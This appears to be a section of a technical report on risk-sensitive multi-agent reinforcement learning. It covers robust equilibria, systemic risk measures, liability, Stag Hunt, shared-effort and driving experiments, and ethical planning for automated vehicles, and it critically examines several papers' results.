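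Agents that each plan for their own worst case can also leave the group exposed to a larger joint loss. Suppose two power companies each fear a fire at their own plant, which would cost the owner 10, and a storm that would cost each of them 8. Each can afford one safeguard, which protects only itself. A company loses at most 8 if it guards against fire and at most 10 if it guards against the storm, so both guard against fire. Each has made the best choice for its own worst case, and the result is a robust equilibrium. But the storm would then cost them 16 together, while the worst total loss would have been 10 if both had guarded against the storm.

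Roch and Wang study agents that maximise their long-run average reward. They prove that some robust games between such agents have no equilibrium in which the agents' policies stay fixed over time. Such an equilibrium does exist if play can always get from any state to any other, but that condition excludes irreversible disasters, which are often the ones that matter most. They also prove that one exists under a weaker condition.

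These equilibria can also be hard to learn. Farhat and colleagues construct a game in which agents that learn only from experience never stop making serious mistakes, however long they train. The worst environment in the agents' sets leads to states that the agents never reach in the real one during training, so they have no experience of those states, just as they have none of a catastrophe that has never happened.

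In the newest result, *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) presents an algorithm whose data requirements depend on the largest number of actions available to any one agent, and no longer on the number of joint actions. With ten agents that have five actions each, the relevant number is 5 instead of almost 10 million. However, halving the permitted error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under an earlier method by Shi and colleagues. The result also assumes a simulator that can start from any state.

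Wang's algorithm finds a robust coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends an action to each agent and no agent can raise its own worst-case return by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. A robust Nash equilibrium would need no mediator, but there is no known efficient way to compute one, even for some two-player games. A mediator could keep agents out of a joint catastrophe, as the traffic light does for the overtaking drivers, but the definition doesn't require this because its condition covers only each agent's own worst-case return.

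### A measure that favours the most risk-sensitive agent

Some agents in a system can also be neglected. *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fei and Xu, 2024) studies agents that maximise the entropic measure with different degrees of caution. Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which adds up how far agents fall short of their best response over all episodes. The standard version counts only the largest shortfall in each episode, so the other agents' shortfalls don't affect it.

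For an entropic agent, the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee grows with the factor

Φ(τ) = (e^(τH) - 1) / (τH)

where H is the number of steps in an episode. In a game with ten steps, Φ is about 2,200 for an agent with τ = 1 and about 1.7 for one with τ = 0.1. The standard measure holds all agents to the looser limit, so it can rate an algorithm as nearly optimal even if the less cautious agent does about 1,300 times worse than it needs to.

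Fei and Xu illustrate this with a game in which each agent chooses a good or a bad action and no agent's choice affects the others. An algorithm can make every agent except the most risk-sensitive one choose the bad action in every episode and still be rated nearly optimal by the measure. The most risk-sensitive agent need not be cautious, because strongly risk-seeking agents have the same effect on the measure.

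Their correction, risk-balanced regret, divides each agent's shortfall by its own Φ before taking the largest. To score well, an algorithm then has to do well for every agent, and Fei and Xu present one that comes close to the best possible result. This removes a bias in how researchers evaluate algorithms, but each agent still maximises its own entropic value, so the corrected measure does not show whether the agents endanger each other or outsiders.

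### Training on the team's tail

The obvious remedy for agents with a common goal is to give each of them the team's return and train them to maximise its CVaR. This targets the team's worst outcomes, but it slows learning. At α = 0.05, only one episode in 20 falls in the tail, and every agent then receives the same low return, whichever of them caused it. Working out which agent was responsible is called the credit assignment problem.

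*RMIX* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains cautious teams for battles in StarCraft II. Each agent estimates a distribution of returns for each of its actions and picks the action with the highest CVaR. During training, a network combines the agents' CVaRs into one figure, which the algorithm adjusts to predict the team's expected reward. The game gives only a team reward, so the algorithm uses each agent's CVaR in place of an individual reward.

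RMIX therefore measures the tail of each agent's estimated share of the team's success. Qiu and colleagues say that the combined figure "is not the global CVaR value" and cite credit assignment as a reason. *RiskQ* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows that RMIX guarantees that the agents' choices match the team's best risk-adjusted choice only at α = 1, where CVaR equals the expected return.

RMIX had higher win rates than existing methods in six battle scenarios, but win rates give little information about disasters. Qiu and colleagues' own analysis suggests that the gains also arose because a smaller α corrects learning algorithms' tendency to overestimate future returns. In one recorded battle of six agents against 24 enemies, one agent drew many enemies away and died, and the others won. A team objective can reward sacrificing a member, which may be fine in a video game but not when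 the members have separate owners.

Shen and colleagues' alternative, RiskQ, models the distribution of the team's return directly. It calculates the team's 5th percentile as a weighted sum of the agents' 5th percentiles, and does the same for every other percentile. If each agent then chooses its own best risk-adjusted action, their joint action is also the best risk-adjusted choice for the team, according to the model. This relies on a strong assumption about how the distributions combine. Percentiles add up this way when the agents' good and bad outcomes coincide, which is also when their CVaRs add up exactly.

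*Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2023) does target the team's tail risk, because its agents minimise the CVaR of the cost averaged over all of them. Each agent knows only its own costs but exchanges estimates with its neighbours, and the paper proves that these estimates converge to a common value. The method requires every agent to observe the full state of the system and to keep communicating throughout training. It includes costs to outsiders only if someone reports them to the network.

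### Limits on the chance of failure

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that at least one agent fails. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) selects a sequence of agents for a task and looks for the smallest loss bound such that, with probability at least 1 - α, no agent in the sequence exceeds it. To simplify the problem, the method divides the permitted probability α among the agents. With ten agents and a limit of 5%, each might get 0.5%. The chance that at least one exceeds the bound is then at most 5%, however their failures are related.

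This approach makes credit assignment easier because each agent has its own allowance. It also needs only sample runs, not a model of the agents, but it takes 200 runs on average to see a failure with a probability of 0.5%.

This constraint is a poor fit for joint catastrophes, however. If the ten agents always fail together, the chance of any failure is only 0.5%, so the system passes easily. If they only ever fail one at a time, the chance is 5% and the system barely passes. The constraint doesn't distinguish one failure from ten, or a loss slightly above the limit from an enormous one.

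### Systemic risk measures

Even a joint-tail objective can miss a disaster if it adds up returns. Suppose an agent can create a 5% chance that an outsider loses 30 and the agent gains 30. The total is zero whatever happens, so the joint CVaR is zero too. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, object to offsetting losses with gains in this way when regulating a financial system. Moallemi explains in Columbia Business School's *Unraveling systemic risk* that a regulator can't take money from profitable firms to subsidise those going bankrupt.

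Chen and colleagues calculate risk in two stages:

ρ(X) = ρ_0(Λ(X_1), Λ(X_2), ...)

X_1 lists each firm's loss in scenario 1, X_2 does the same for scenario 2, and so on. The aggregation function Λ turns each list into a single number, and the base risk measure ρ_0, which could be CVaR, summarises these numbers across scenarios. If Λ adds up losses and leaves out gains, the event above counts as a loss of 30. The choice of Λ also determines whether one firm losing 100 counts as worse than 100 firms losing 1 each.

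In Chen and colleagues' main framework, doubling all losses doubles the risk, and a blend of two economies is never riskier than the average of their risks. Together, these rules imply that the combined risk of several failures never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. The simultaneous failure of ten identical firms therefore can't count as more than ten times as bad as the failure of one. They also extend the approach to measures that drop the doubling rule. These measures suit joint catastrophes better, since a society may be able to recover from any single failure but not from all of them at once.

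The framework also gives a shadow price for each firm and scenario, which is the amount by which the system's risk rises if that firm loses slightly more in that scenario. Limits on each bank's own tail risk provide no such price. A regulator can use shadow prices to tax each firm for its contribution, and Chen and colleagues show that such a tax can align the firms' incentives with the regulator's aims. In the earlier risk-shifting example, each unit of the outsider's loss lowers the joint CVaR by one unit. A charge of 30 would turn the agent's gain of 10 into a net loss of 20, which is exactly the change in the joint CVaR.

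This requires the regulator to know what every party would lose in every scenario, including ones that have never occurred, and the prices change whenever the agents change their behaviour. *Can Nash inform capital requirements?* (2025) reduces the computation needed for networks of banks, where older methods become unmanageable as the number of banks grows. It divides the system's risk among the banks through a game that can be solved as a single optimisation problem.

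It also matters when capital is provided. *A unified approach to systemic risk measures via acceptance sets* (2018) contrasts two kinds of measure. The first adds up all the risks and then measures the cash needed to secure the system. The second measures the capital that individual institutions need before the risks are added up. The second kind seems more relevant to independent agents, which can't count on sharing their resources once a disaster has begun.

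### Liability

Liability makes an agent pay for the harm it does to others, so that harm counts in the tail of its own returns. With full liability, shifting its risk onto an outsider would give the agent a CVaR of -30 instead of 0, so it keeps the original risk of losing 10. A court measures harm after it has happened, so it doesn't need to predict every scenario. But it must trace the harm to a particular agent, which is difficult when several contributed, and an agent can't pay more than it owns.

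Suppose an accident has a 10% chance of happening and would cause harm of 100. An agent can reduce the chance to 4% by taking care, which costs 4. Care is worthwhile for society because it prevents 6 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the agent pays whenever it causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it did not take proper care.

| Rule | Neutral agent takes care if its assets exceed | Agent with α = 0.1 takes care if its assets exceed |
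|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 67 | 6.7 |
| Negligence | 40 | 4 |

Shavell proved that the negligence rule induces proper care at lower asset levels, because taking care removes the liability instead of just making it less likely. However, the court must then determine how much care the agent took and how much was enough.

Caution helps here by reducing the assets needed by a factor of ten. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) similarly shows that some risk-averse people who couldn't pay in full take more care than some who could. But the thresholds in the table would be the same if the accident did 100,000 of harm, even though that much harm would justify far more expensive precautions.

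Insurance can extend liability beyond an agent's assets, and cautious agents are more likely to buy it. Under strict liability, a neutral agent with assets of 30 would rather stay uninsured, with an expected loss of 3, than pay for cover. An agent with α = 0.1 would take care even without insurance, but its CVaR would be -16. If the insurer can check that it takes care, full cover costs 4 and care costs another 4, so the agent buys the policy and loses a certain 8. If the insurer can't check, full cover costs 10. The agent still prefers that to -16, but once insured it has no reason to take care, and the probability of an accident rises from 4% to 10%. In Shavell's more general model, agents in this position buy only partial cover and usually take less care than they should.

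Shavell (2005) examines another remedy, requiring a minimum level of assets from anyone who engages in a dangerous activity. In the example, a requirement of 67 under strict liability would ensure that even neutral agents took care. It would also exclude cautious agents with assets of 30, who would have taken care anyway.

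## Experiments: trained agents in coordination and shared-effort games

In theory, caution about a partner undermines cooperation in stag hunts but helps sustain it in shared tasks. Agents in the theory know the payoffs and often know how their partner behaves, whereas trained agents have to learn both, usually while the partner is also learning. Researchers test trained agents in self-play, with the partners they trained with, and in cross-play, with partners they have never encountered. Cross-play is closer to real use, where agents from different developers interact.

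### The Stag Hunt on a grid

Slumbers and colleagues put two agents on a five-by-five grid with one stag and two plants. An agent gets 2 points for walking over a plant. If the agents step onto the stag together, each gets 5, but an agent that meets the stag alone loses 2. The training method builds a population of policies. In each round, the algorithm records how existing policies do against each other, chooses a mix of them, and trains a new policy to do well against that mix. The risk-averse version subtracts a penalty for variance when it computes the mix and when it trains the new policy. Five baselines choose the mix in other ways and have no variance penalty.

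The last column below weights the average counts by the game's rewards.

| Training method | Stags caught | Gorings | Plants gathered | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 0.5 | 5.7 | 19.9 | 31 |
| Nash equilibrium | 28.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 134 |
| Newest policy only | 28.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 141 |
| Equal mix of all policies | 25.8 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 118 |
| Two equilibria that allow for mistakes | 26.9–27.5 | 4.5–4.9 | 1.2 | 127–131 |

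The cautious agents gave up about three quarters of the reward, and the stag still gored them more often than it gored agents from four of the five baselines. Most of these differences are about as large as the variation between the five training runs, so caution may not have increased injuries, but there is no sign that it reduced them. Foraging is safe in the simple payoff table whatever the partner does, but on the grid the stag walks towards the nearest player at every step, so it also catches foragers.

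It is not even clear that the agents switched to plants because they distrusted their partners. The training step replaces each reward g with

g - λg² + 2λgy

where y is the agent's average reward per step and λ is 0.15. Early in training, when y is close to zero, catching a stag scores 5 - 3.75 = 1.25 and gathering a plant scores 2 - 0.6 = 1.4. At that stage, the agent would do better with plants even if its partner never let it down. The known flaw of variance penalties, which Slumbers and colleagues acknowledge, could therefore account for part of the result.

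They also ran 1,000 test episodes that paired the cautious population with the Nash-trained one. The Nash-trained agents kept trying to hunt because their policies were fixed and they couldn't communicate. The stag caught them alone many times, while the cautious agents gathered plants and stayed safe. This directly shows risk shifting between trained agents. A partner that was still learning would probably have given up the hunt eventually, as the neutral hunter does in the theory, but only after taking losses.

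The same method looks better in random coordination games with 100 or 500 actions. Both players receive the same payoff in every outcome of these games, so neither can shift a loss onto the other. The risk-averse solution could match any average return the baselines reached, with less variance.

### Lower returns, but steadier ones

Gonzales and colleagues used a larger grid and a different kind of caution. Their agents each pick up a stag or a hare token, then meet to receive payoffs of 4 each for two stags, 2 for any hare and 0 for an unmatched stag. Hares lie close to the starting points and stags lie in the corners. The algorithm estimates the value of every combination of actions, then solves for the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, in which agents are cautious about their partners and choose with slight randomness. In these experiments a lower τ means more caution, the reverse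 of the convention in this report and of the definitions earlier in their paper.

The most cautious pairs settled on hares and earned a team return of about 20, while the bolder pairs hunted stags and earned about 60. Switching from stags to hares lowers the payoff from 4 to 2, which alone should only halve the return. The cautious pairs also seem to have completed fewer exchanges, even though hares were closer.

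The agents were also tested with an erratic partner that, with some probability, ignored its training and repeated a fixed action, such as moving in one direction. The cautious agents kept most of their return at every probability tested, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs. But these losses are measured relative to each agent's own return with a reliable partner, and an agent that keeps all of 20 ends up with the same return as one that loses two thirds of 60. All of these results come from a single training seed, so another run could turn out differently.

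### Shared effort: what the theorems promise

The evidence from shared tasks supports the opposite conclusion. Qu and colleagues study games in which agents receive a common reward but each is penalized for its own effort, and they prove two theorems about strategic risk aversion in these games.

The first concerns games in which efforts add up and the shared reward is a quadratic function of the total. The expected shared reward then always rises with τ, up to the point where the entropic measure stops being finite. In their example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance a. The shared reward is minus half the squared distance that remains, and each robot pays half the square of its own force. In equilibrium each pushes with an average force of

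a / (3 - τε/2)

where ε is the noise in the agents' choices. Risk-neutral robots each push with a force of a/3, so the object covers only two thirds of the distance. Each robot stops short because it counts only its own cost and its own share of the benefit. A cautious robot guards against a partner that pushes too little, so it pushes harder itself.

Excluding a constant due to noise, each neutral robot's net return is -0.111a². It improves to -0.100a² when τε = 1 and the object covers 80% of the distance. Beyond that, the extra effort outweighs the benefit, and the return falls towards -0.125a² as τε approaches 2. Qu and colleagues call the theorem a "free lunch", which is fair for moderate but not extreme caution.

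The second theorem concerns free-riding, measured as the difference δ between the amounts that effort subtracts from the two agents' rewards. In a symmetric two-player game, no equilibrium has free-riding above δ once τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and on ε. As in the theory, an agent that guards against low effort from its partner has a reason to work.

The table shows how this affects the outcome of the shared task from the theory, where the reward is 1 and contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.4. It lists the equilibria at ε = 0.2. The last column assumes that many such pairs split up and their members meet at random.

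| τ | Each agent contributes | Task fails with training partner | Task fails with random partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 88% and 20% | 9% | 21% |
| 1 | 61% each | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 79% each | 4% | 4% |

Free-riding disappears at about τ = 0.8, although for δ = 0.1 the theorem guarantees this only when τ exceeds about 246. But two moderately cautious agents fail more often than a worker and a shirker who stay together, because the worker is nearly always working. Cautious pairs fail less often than the worker and shirker only when τ is above about 3.5. Free-riding is more dangerous when partners change, since two agents that both learned to shirk can then be paired, and such pairs fail 65% of the time.

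### Shared effort: what trained agents did

Qu and colleagues turn the idea into a training algorithm. Each agent's imagined adversary is a second program that takes the partner's place during training. They compare this algorithm with independent PPO, a standard method in which each agent trains with its partner, and give both methods the same amount of experience.

The first test is a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about cooking in a shared kitchen. Both agents get a reward of 1 when either picks up an onion and 10 when either puts one in the pot. Each agent loses 0.2 for every move it makes and 2 for a collision. Thirty agents were trained with each method, and all 60 were paired with each other.

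The standard method always produced a free-rider that stood still while its partner did the cooking. Such pairs did well, but performance collapsed when two free-riders met. With τ = 10, both agents worked, their reward was higher even with their training partners, and it stayed about the same with partners they had not trained with. Free-riding persisted at low values of τ and vanished as τ rose, in line with the second theorem.

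In Tag, two agents chase a third and share a reward whenever either catches it. Cautious chasers had slightly lower returns in training than standard ones. But they kept almost all of their return when they met new teammates or a new runner, while the standard chasers lost much of theirs. A more reliable team leaves the runner worse off, and the team's reward does not include that harm.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. Agents that train together can develop private codes that other agents don't understand. In small versions for two and four players, the cautious agents' scores fell less than the standard agents' in cross-play, where agents play with partners they didn't train with. Only a little caution (τ = 0.01) was needed, but the sample of ten agents per method is fairly small.

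In the last test, two language models solved grade-school maths problems separately, then saw each other's answers and revised their own over two further rounds. The score was joint accuracy, the share of problems that both models got right in the end. Caution raised joint accuracy in all six pairings of separately trained models of different sizes. The largest gain was from 71.1% to 84.8%, a relative improvement of 19%. The other five gains were between 3% and 8%.

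Qu and colleagues also paired their models with an untrained one that often gave wrong answers. Cautious training again improved the trained model's own accuracy, in one case from 58.7% to 67.1%. Accuracy before the debate barely differed between the two training methods, so the cautious models had become harder to mislead rather than better at maths. The models were small, with at most four billion parameters, and the worst outcome was a wrong answer to a school problem.

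### Why the experiments disagree

Gonzales and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they ran the same algorithm in a Stag Hunt and in a fuller version of Overcooked, where two agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it for a shared reward of 20. The caution that cut returns to a third in the Stag Hunt made little difference to self-play returns in Overcooked. Caution also helped when the partner repeated a fixed action 30% of the time. Moderately cautious agents then kept 60% to 80% of their return, while less cautious, risk-neutral and Nash-trained agents kept less than 40%.

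A cook can still finish the job if its partner fails, but a stag hunter cannot, which is the difference the theory describes. An agent that prepares for an unreliable partner therefore learns to abandon its partner in the Stag Hunt and to cover for it in the kitchen.

In the maths debate, one model's correct answer adds nothing to joint accuracy if the other model ends up wrong, just as hunting stag is worthless if the partner doesn't join in. Unlike the Stag Hunt, though, the debate has no safe option that gives a reward whatever the partner does, so a model can prepare for a bad partner only by reasoning more carefully and resisting the partner's mistakes. Hanabi also gives players no way to leave the team and collect a safe reward. Caution therefore seems to damage cooperation when a partner's failure makes one's own effort worthless and a safe alternative is also available.

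Both studies also checked whether noisy choices alone could explain the gains. Qu and colleagues found that extra randomness in training did not produce reliable cross-play in Overcooked or Tag. In the soup-making game, noisy but risk-neutral agents did no better than Nash-trained agents with partners they had not trained with. These results suggest that risk aversion itself contributed to the gains.

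In that game, moderately cautious agents paired with Nash-trained strangers received two to three times as much reward as their partners. Both agents receive the same reward for a delivery, so the difference must come from the smaller rewards for individual steps, such as putting an onion in the pot. The cautious agent therefore did more of the rewarded work, but this is not evidence that the pair delivered more soup.

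### Caution about learning instead of returns

*The Price of Paranoia* accepts that caution breaks up stag hunts and tries to fix this by moving the caution elsewhere. It first considers an agent that values the stag at its mean return minus β standard deviations, as an approximation to entropic value-at-risk. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the standard deviation is √(q(1 - q)) times the payoff spread Δ, which is the gap between a successful hunt and a failed one. The agent then cooperates when

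q - β√(q(1 - q)) ≥ p

where p is the risk-neutral threshold. With payoffs of 5, 2 and -5, the threshold rises from 70% for a neutral agent to 87% at β = 0.5. The paper calls this the EVaR paradox.

Its printed formula mistakenly divides the increase by Δ, which has already cancelled out. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten should not change how sure an agent has to be of its partner. At β = 0.5 the printed formula gives 72% instead of 87%, so it gets the direction right but greatly understates the problem.

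The proposed remedy leaves the returns alone and changes how fast the agent learns from them. A standard learning algorithm compares each reward with the agent's recent average, b, and makes the action more likely if the reward was higher and less likely if it was lower. The paper's algorithm multiplies the updates for hunting the stag, but not for hunting hares, by

1 / (1 + βv)

where v = q(1 - q) measures how unpredictable the partner is, using the agent's running estimate of q. An agent with an erratic partner therefore reacts less to each hunt. A further rule raises β when rewards fall and lowers it when they recover.

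The paper claims that this lowers the threshold for cooperation in any symmetric coordination game. Working through the update rule gives a more limited result. If h is the payoff from hares, the threshold is

p - βv(b - h)/Δ

Because the paper's version lacks the factor b - h, its effect depends on the agent's past. At β = 1, an agent that remembers an average reward of 5 keeps hunting until its partner's cooperation falls below 63%, while an agent that remembers an average of 0 doesn't start hunting until its partner's cooperation reaches 74%. If the remembered average always matches current rewards, the threshold does not move. The method therefore helps agents keep cooperating through a temporary setback, which is its stated purpose, but it can also cause them to keep defecting.

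The paper calls positive β risk-averse in its theory, but it calls β = 1 risk-seeking in the main experiment and risk-averse in an additional one, so it is safer to go by what β does. In the main experiment, agents with β = 1, which damps the updates, hunted the stag more than 92% of the time, compared with only about 10% for agents with β = -1, which amplifies them. Agents trained with ordinary PPO did so between 63% and 75% of the time.

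However, the partner in this experiment drew a new random strategy at every step, so it cooperated about half the time on average, whatever the agent did. With payoffs of 5, 2 and -5, hunting the stag with such a partner would earn an average of 0, compared with 2 for hunting hares, so a 92% stag rate would be a serious mistake. The experiment also doesn't test the problem that motivates the paper, in which two agents disrupt each other's cooperation while both are learning.

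In the additional experiment, β = 1 had the opposite effect. When 40% of the partner's behaviour was noise, agents with β of 1 or 2 cooperated about half the time, while agents with β of 0 or -1 did so more than 90% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence for the EVaR paradox. That interpretation would make sense if β applied to returns here instead of updates.

The paper also predicts gains in a game it labels Chicken, with payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting and -1 for cooperating alone. But defecting against a cooperator lowers a player's payoff from 4 to 2, so the game is a Stag Hunt and the prediction doesn't apply to standoffs like Chicken.

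### Risking only past gains

An agent can also start out cautious and take more risks as it gains experience. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposes an algorithm called ARCTIC that limits how much an agent may lose compared with its maximin strategy. The limit starts at zero, and the agent at first assumes the worst of its partner. Whenever it expects to earn more than the maximin value in a round, it adds the surplus to the limit. As the limit rises, the agent gives more weight to the belief that its partner will reward cooperation.

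Roman and colleagues show that when cooperation returns as much in extra reward as it put at risk, the probability of cooperating can grow by a factor of up to about 1.6 per round. An agent that starts at 1% can reach full cooperation in about 10 rounds, and one that starts at 0.1% in about 15. Over a long relationship, an agent that takes only a small initial risk therefore gives up almost nothing. But an agent that starts at exactly zero has nothing to put at risk until its partner, or an accident, gives it a surplus.

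Agents were trained on 100 rounds of a Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, and mutual defection gives each 0.25. If only one agent cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 0.75. The scores below are totals over the 100 rounds.

| Agent | With its own kind | With a defector | With a standard agent | Standard agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.5 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
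| ARCTIC, allowance starts at 0 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 94.3 | 78.6 |
| ARCTIC, allowance starts at 1 | 73.4 | 24.6 | 95.2 | 81.9 |

With no initial allowance, the agents are almost perfectly safe against a defector but hardly cooperate with each other. With an allowance equal to the full range of payoffs in one round, each agent scores 46 points more when the agents play each other and only 0.3 points less against a defector. This is the best trade-off between safety and cooperation in these experiments, although it comes from three training runs in a very simple game.

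The last two columns show that ARCTIC's remaining caution hurts its partner more than itself. When a standard agent meets ARCTIC instead of another standard agent, it loses about 21 points, while ARCTIC loses only about 5. The standard agent cooperates from the start and takes losses until ARCTIC has built up enough of an allowance to cooperate too.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two standard agents defected throughout and scored 25 each, while two ARCTIC agents scored 34, or 45 with the initial allowance. Constant cooperation would have earned 75. The ARCTIC agents did better because they believe their partner will reward cooperation, not because they are cautious.

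The algorithm has to know the maximin value and tell which actions are cooperative, both of which are hard in complex environments. Roman and colleagues also point out that a clever partner could exploit the agent by leaving it just above its maximin value and taking everything else.

### Optimism and its limits

If caution ruins stag hunts, optimism might rescue them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the entropic measure so that a helper, instead of an adversary, alters the probabilities:

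max over p of { E_p[R] - KL(p, P)/τ } = (1/τ) log E[exp(τR)]

Optimistic agents coordinated better on cooperative benchmarks than risk-neutral ones. Consider a Stag Hunt where the payoffs are 5 for hunting the stag together, 2 for hunting hare and -5 for hunting the stag alone. An optimistic agent with τ = 0.1 hunts the stag when it is at least 59% sure that its partner will too. A neutral agent has to be 70% sure, and a cautious one with the same τ has to be 80% sure. *The Price of Paranoia* objects that optimistic agents are good at discovering cooperation but lose it again when partners behave erratically.

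Such an agent causes a more serious problem if it ends up in a different game, and a developer who trains agents only on teamwork would have no warning of it. In the overtaking game, an optimist with τ = 0.1 has a critical risk of 85%, compared with 23% for a neutral driver. In the symmetric equilibrium, two optimists block the road in about 73% of encounters, compared with 5% for two neutral drivers.

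### When some members have less to lose

Almost none of these games contains a joint catastrophe. Their worst outcomes are a goring, a missed delivery or a wrong answer. The collective-risk game comes closer, because each member of a group can contribute part of its money toward a target, and if the group falls short, members may lose everything they have left. Economists use this game as a simple model of climate change.

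Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk*, simulated this game with populations of learning agents. Cooperation fell and collective losses rose when some members faced a greater risk than others. The researchers varied how much risk the agents faced but did not vary how cautious the agents were.

Suppose each member of a group has 10 units of money, contributing costs 2, and one member's contribution will decide whether the group succeeds. A risk-neutral member contributes if failure would give it at least a 20% chance of losing everything. A member that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 contributes if that chance is at least 2%. Caution can therefore lead members who are only slightly exposed to contribute, provided they trust the others to do so too. A member who would lose nothing if the group failed keeps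 its money at every α, and will contribute only if someone makes it share the group's losses.

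## Experiments: trained agents in driving, Chicken and bargaining

A head-on collision is closer to a joint catastrophe than a goring or a missed delivery, because it harms both drivers and either might have prevented it by waiting. The experiments in this section come nearest to deterrence and bargaining. Only a few vary how cautious the agents are, but the others help explain what caution would have to prevent.

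### Overtaking in a simulator

Slumbers and colleagues built a driving simulation of their overtaking game. Two trained cars approach each other on a two-way road, each behind three slow cars. A trained car earns a reward of 0.2 for every step at a good speed, which is faster than the slow cars travel, so it has an incentive to overtake. It gets 2 for reaching the end of the road, loses 2 if it crashes and loses 0.1 whenever it comes very close to another car.

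The cars were trained with the method from the grid Stag Hunt, which builds up a pool of policies while penalising variance, here over seven rounds. Every policy in the pool has at least a small probability of being used, so even a rarely used reckless policy adds to the variance that the others are penalised for. In the tests, both cars drew their policies from the same pool.

| Training method | Crashes in 50 episodes | Arrivals | Average reward |
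|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 5.5 | 46 | 4.4 |
| Nash equilibrium | 39.5 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| Newest policy only | 38.5 | 11.5 | 1.0 |
| Equal mix of all policies | 42 | 8 | -0.7 |
| Two equilibria that allow for mistakes | 41.5–43 | 7–8.5 | 0.3–1.6 |

The cautious cars waited behind the slow traffic until the oncoming lane was clear, then overtook. The Nash-trained cars pulled out at once and usually crashed in the middle of the road. This is the largest reduction in crashes of any experiment in this section.

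The exact figures are unreliable. The paper describes them as results from five training runs, but an average of five whole numbers can't end in .5. The reported spreads match two runs, with 5 and 6 crashes for the cautious cars. The cautious cars' crashes and arrivals also add up to more than 50. These inconsistencies couldn't explain a sevenfold difference, but they could hide a lot of variation between runs.

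A bigger problem is that the baselines crashed in 77% to 86% of episodes, whereas two risk-neutral drivers in the payoff-table version of the game block the road in about 5% of encounters. The simulated baselines may have trained badly, or they may have become stuck in a bad equilibrium, because an overtaking car enters the oncoming car's lane and can hit a driver who stays in lane. Either way, doing better than baselines that crash this often is weak evidence that caution prevents rare disasters, and the cautious cars still crashed in 11% of episodes.

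It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from risk aversion itself. The variance penalty distorts individual rewards, as it did in the Stag Hunt, and its weight λ is 0.5 here instead of 0.15. Early in training, the penalty makes a crash count as -4 instead of -2 and cuts the bonus for arriving from 2 to 0, but barely changes the reward for speed. A risk-neutral car with a heavier crash penalty might have learned to drive just as patiently, but Slumbers and colleagues did not test one.

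They also did not report a test in which a cautious car met a Nash-trained one, although they did report such a test for the Stag Hunt. In the payoff table, the cautious driver gives way and the other gets 20, but in the simulator the cautious car might give way and still be hit. Only a mixed test could show whether one cautious driver is enough to prevent the crash or both have to be cautious.

### Who bears the risk on the road

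Crash counts for two identical cars can't reveal risk shifting. Researchers have studied it more directly in automated driving by changing whose harm a car's planning software takes into account.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) argue in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that passengers have an incentive to ride in a car that protects them whatever the harm to others, so manufacturers have an incentive to build one. The researchers estimate harm from the sudden change in each party's speed, which depends on the other party's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A planner that counts only harm to its own passengers therefore has almost no safety reason to avoid hitting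 the pedestrian.

Their alternative generates many possible paths and estimates the risk R_i that each path creates for every road user i, as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm. Among the paths that stay below a maximum acceptable risk, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost. That cost includes comfort, travel time and a risk term, which in the tests was

w_B × (average of R_i) + w_E × (average of |R_i - R_j|) + w_M × (greatest possible harm)^γ

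The weights w were equal. The first part lowers the total risk and the second spreads it more evenly. The third is a worst-case rule, because it is based on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely.

The researchers ran 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with this ethical planner, a selfish one and one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks that each group of road users faced. The car's own risk was similar under the selfish and ethical planners, but the risk to other road users was much lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. So the selfish planner put others in more danger while making its own passengers little safer.

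The collisions that occurred in the simulation caused about the same total harm to other road users under both planners, but there were too few to tell whether the lower estimated risk would eventually mean less harm.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the earlier planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's own viewpoint. A car may calculate that it can safely cut in from another driver's blind spot, but that driver can't predict the manoeuvre and may react badly. They therefore calculate each risk twice, once with the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once with that road user's uncertainty about the car. They compare a selfish planner, an altruistic planner that considers only the risks to others, and a collective planner that weights both sides' risks equally.

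Across 683 scenarios, the collective planner accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for the car than the selfish one did, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. At a T-junction, the selfish car turned left in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective one let it pass. Yet the average distance the two cars covered differed by less than 2% in every group of scenarios. The collective car could also be assertive when merging. It accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers could predict its path well, and waited for a larger gap if they couldn't.

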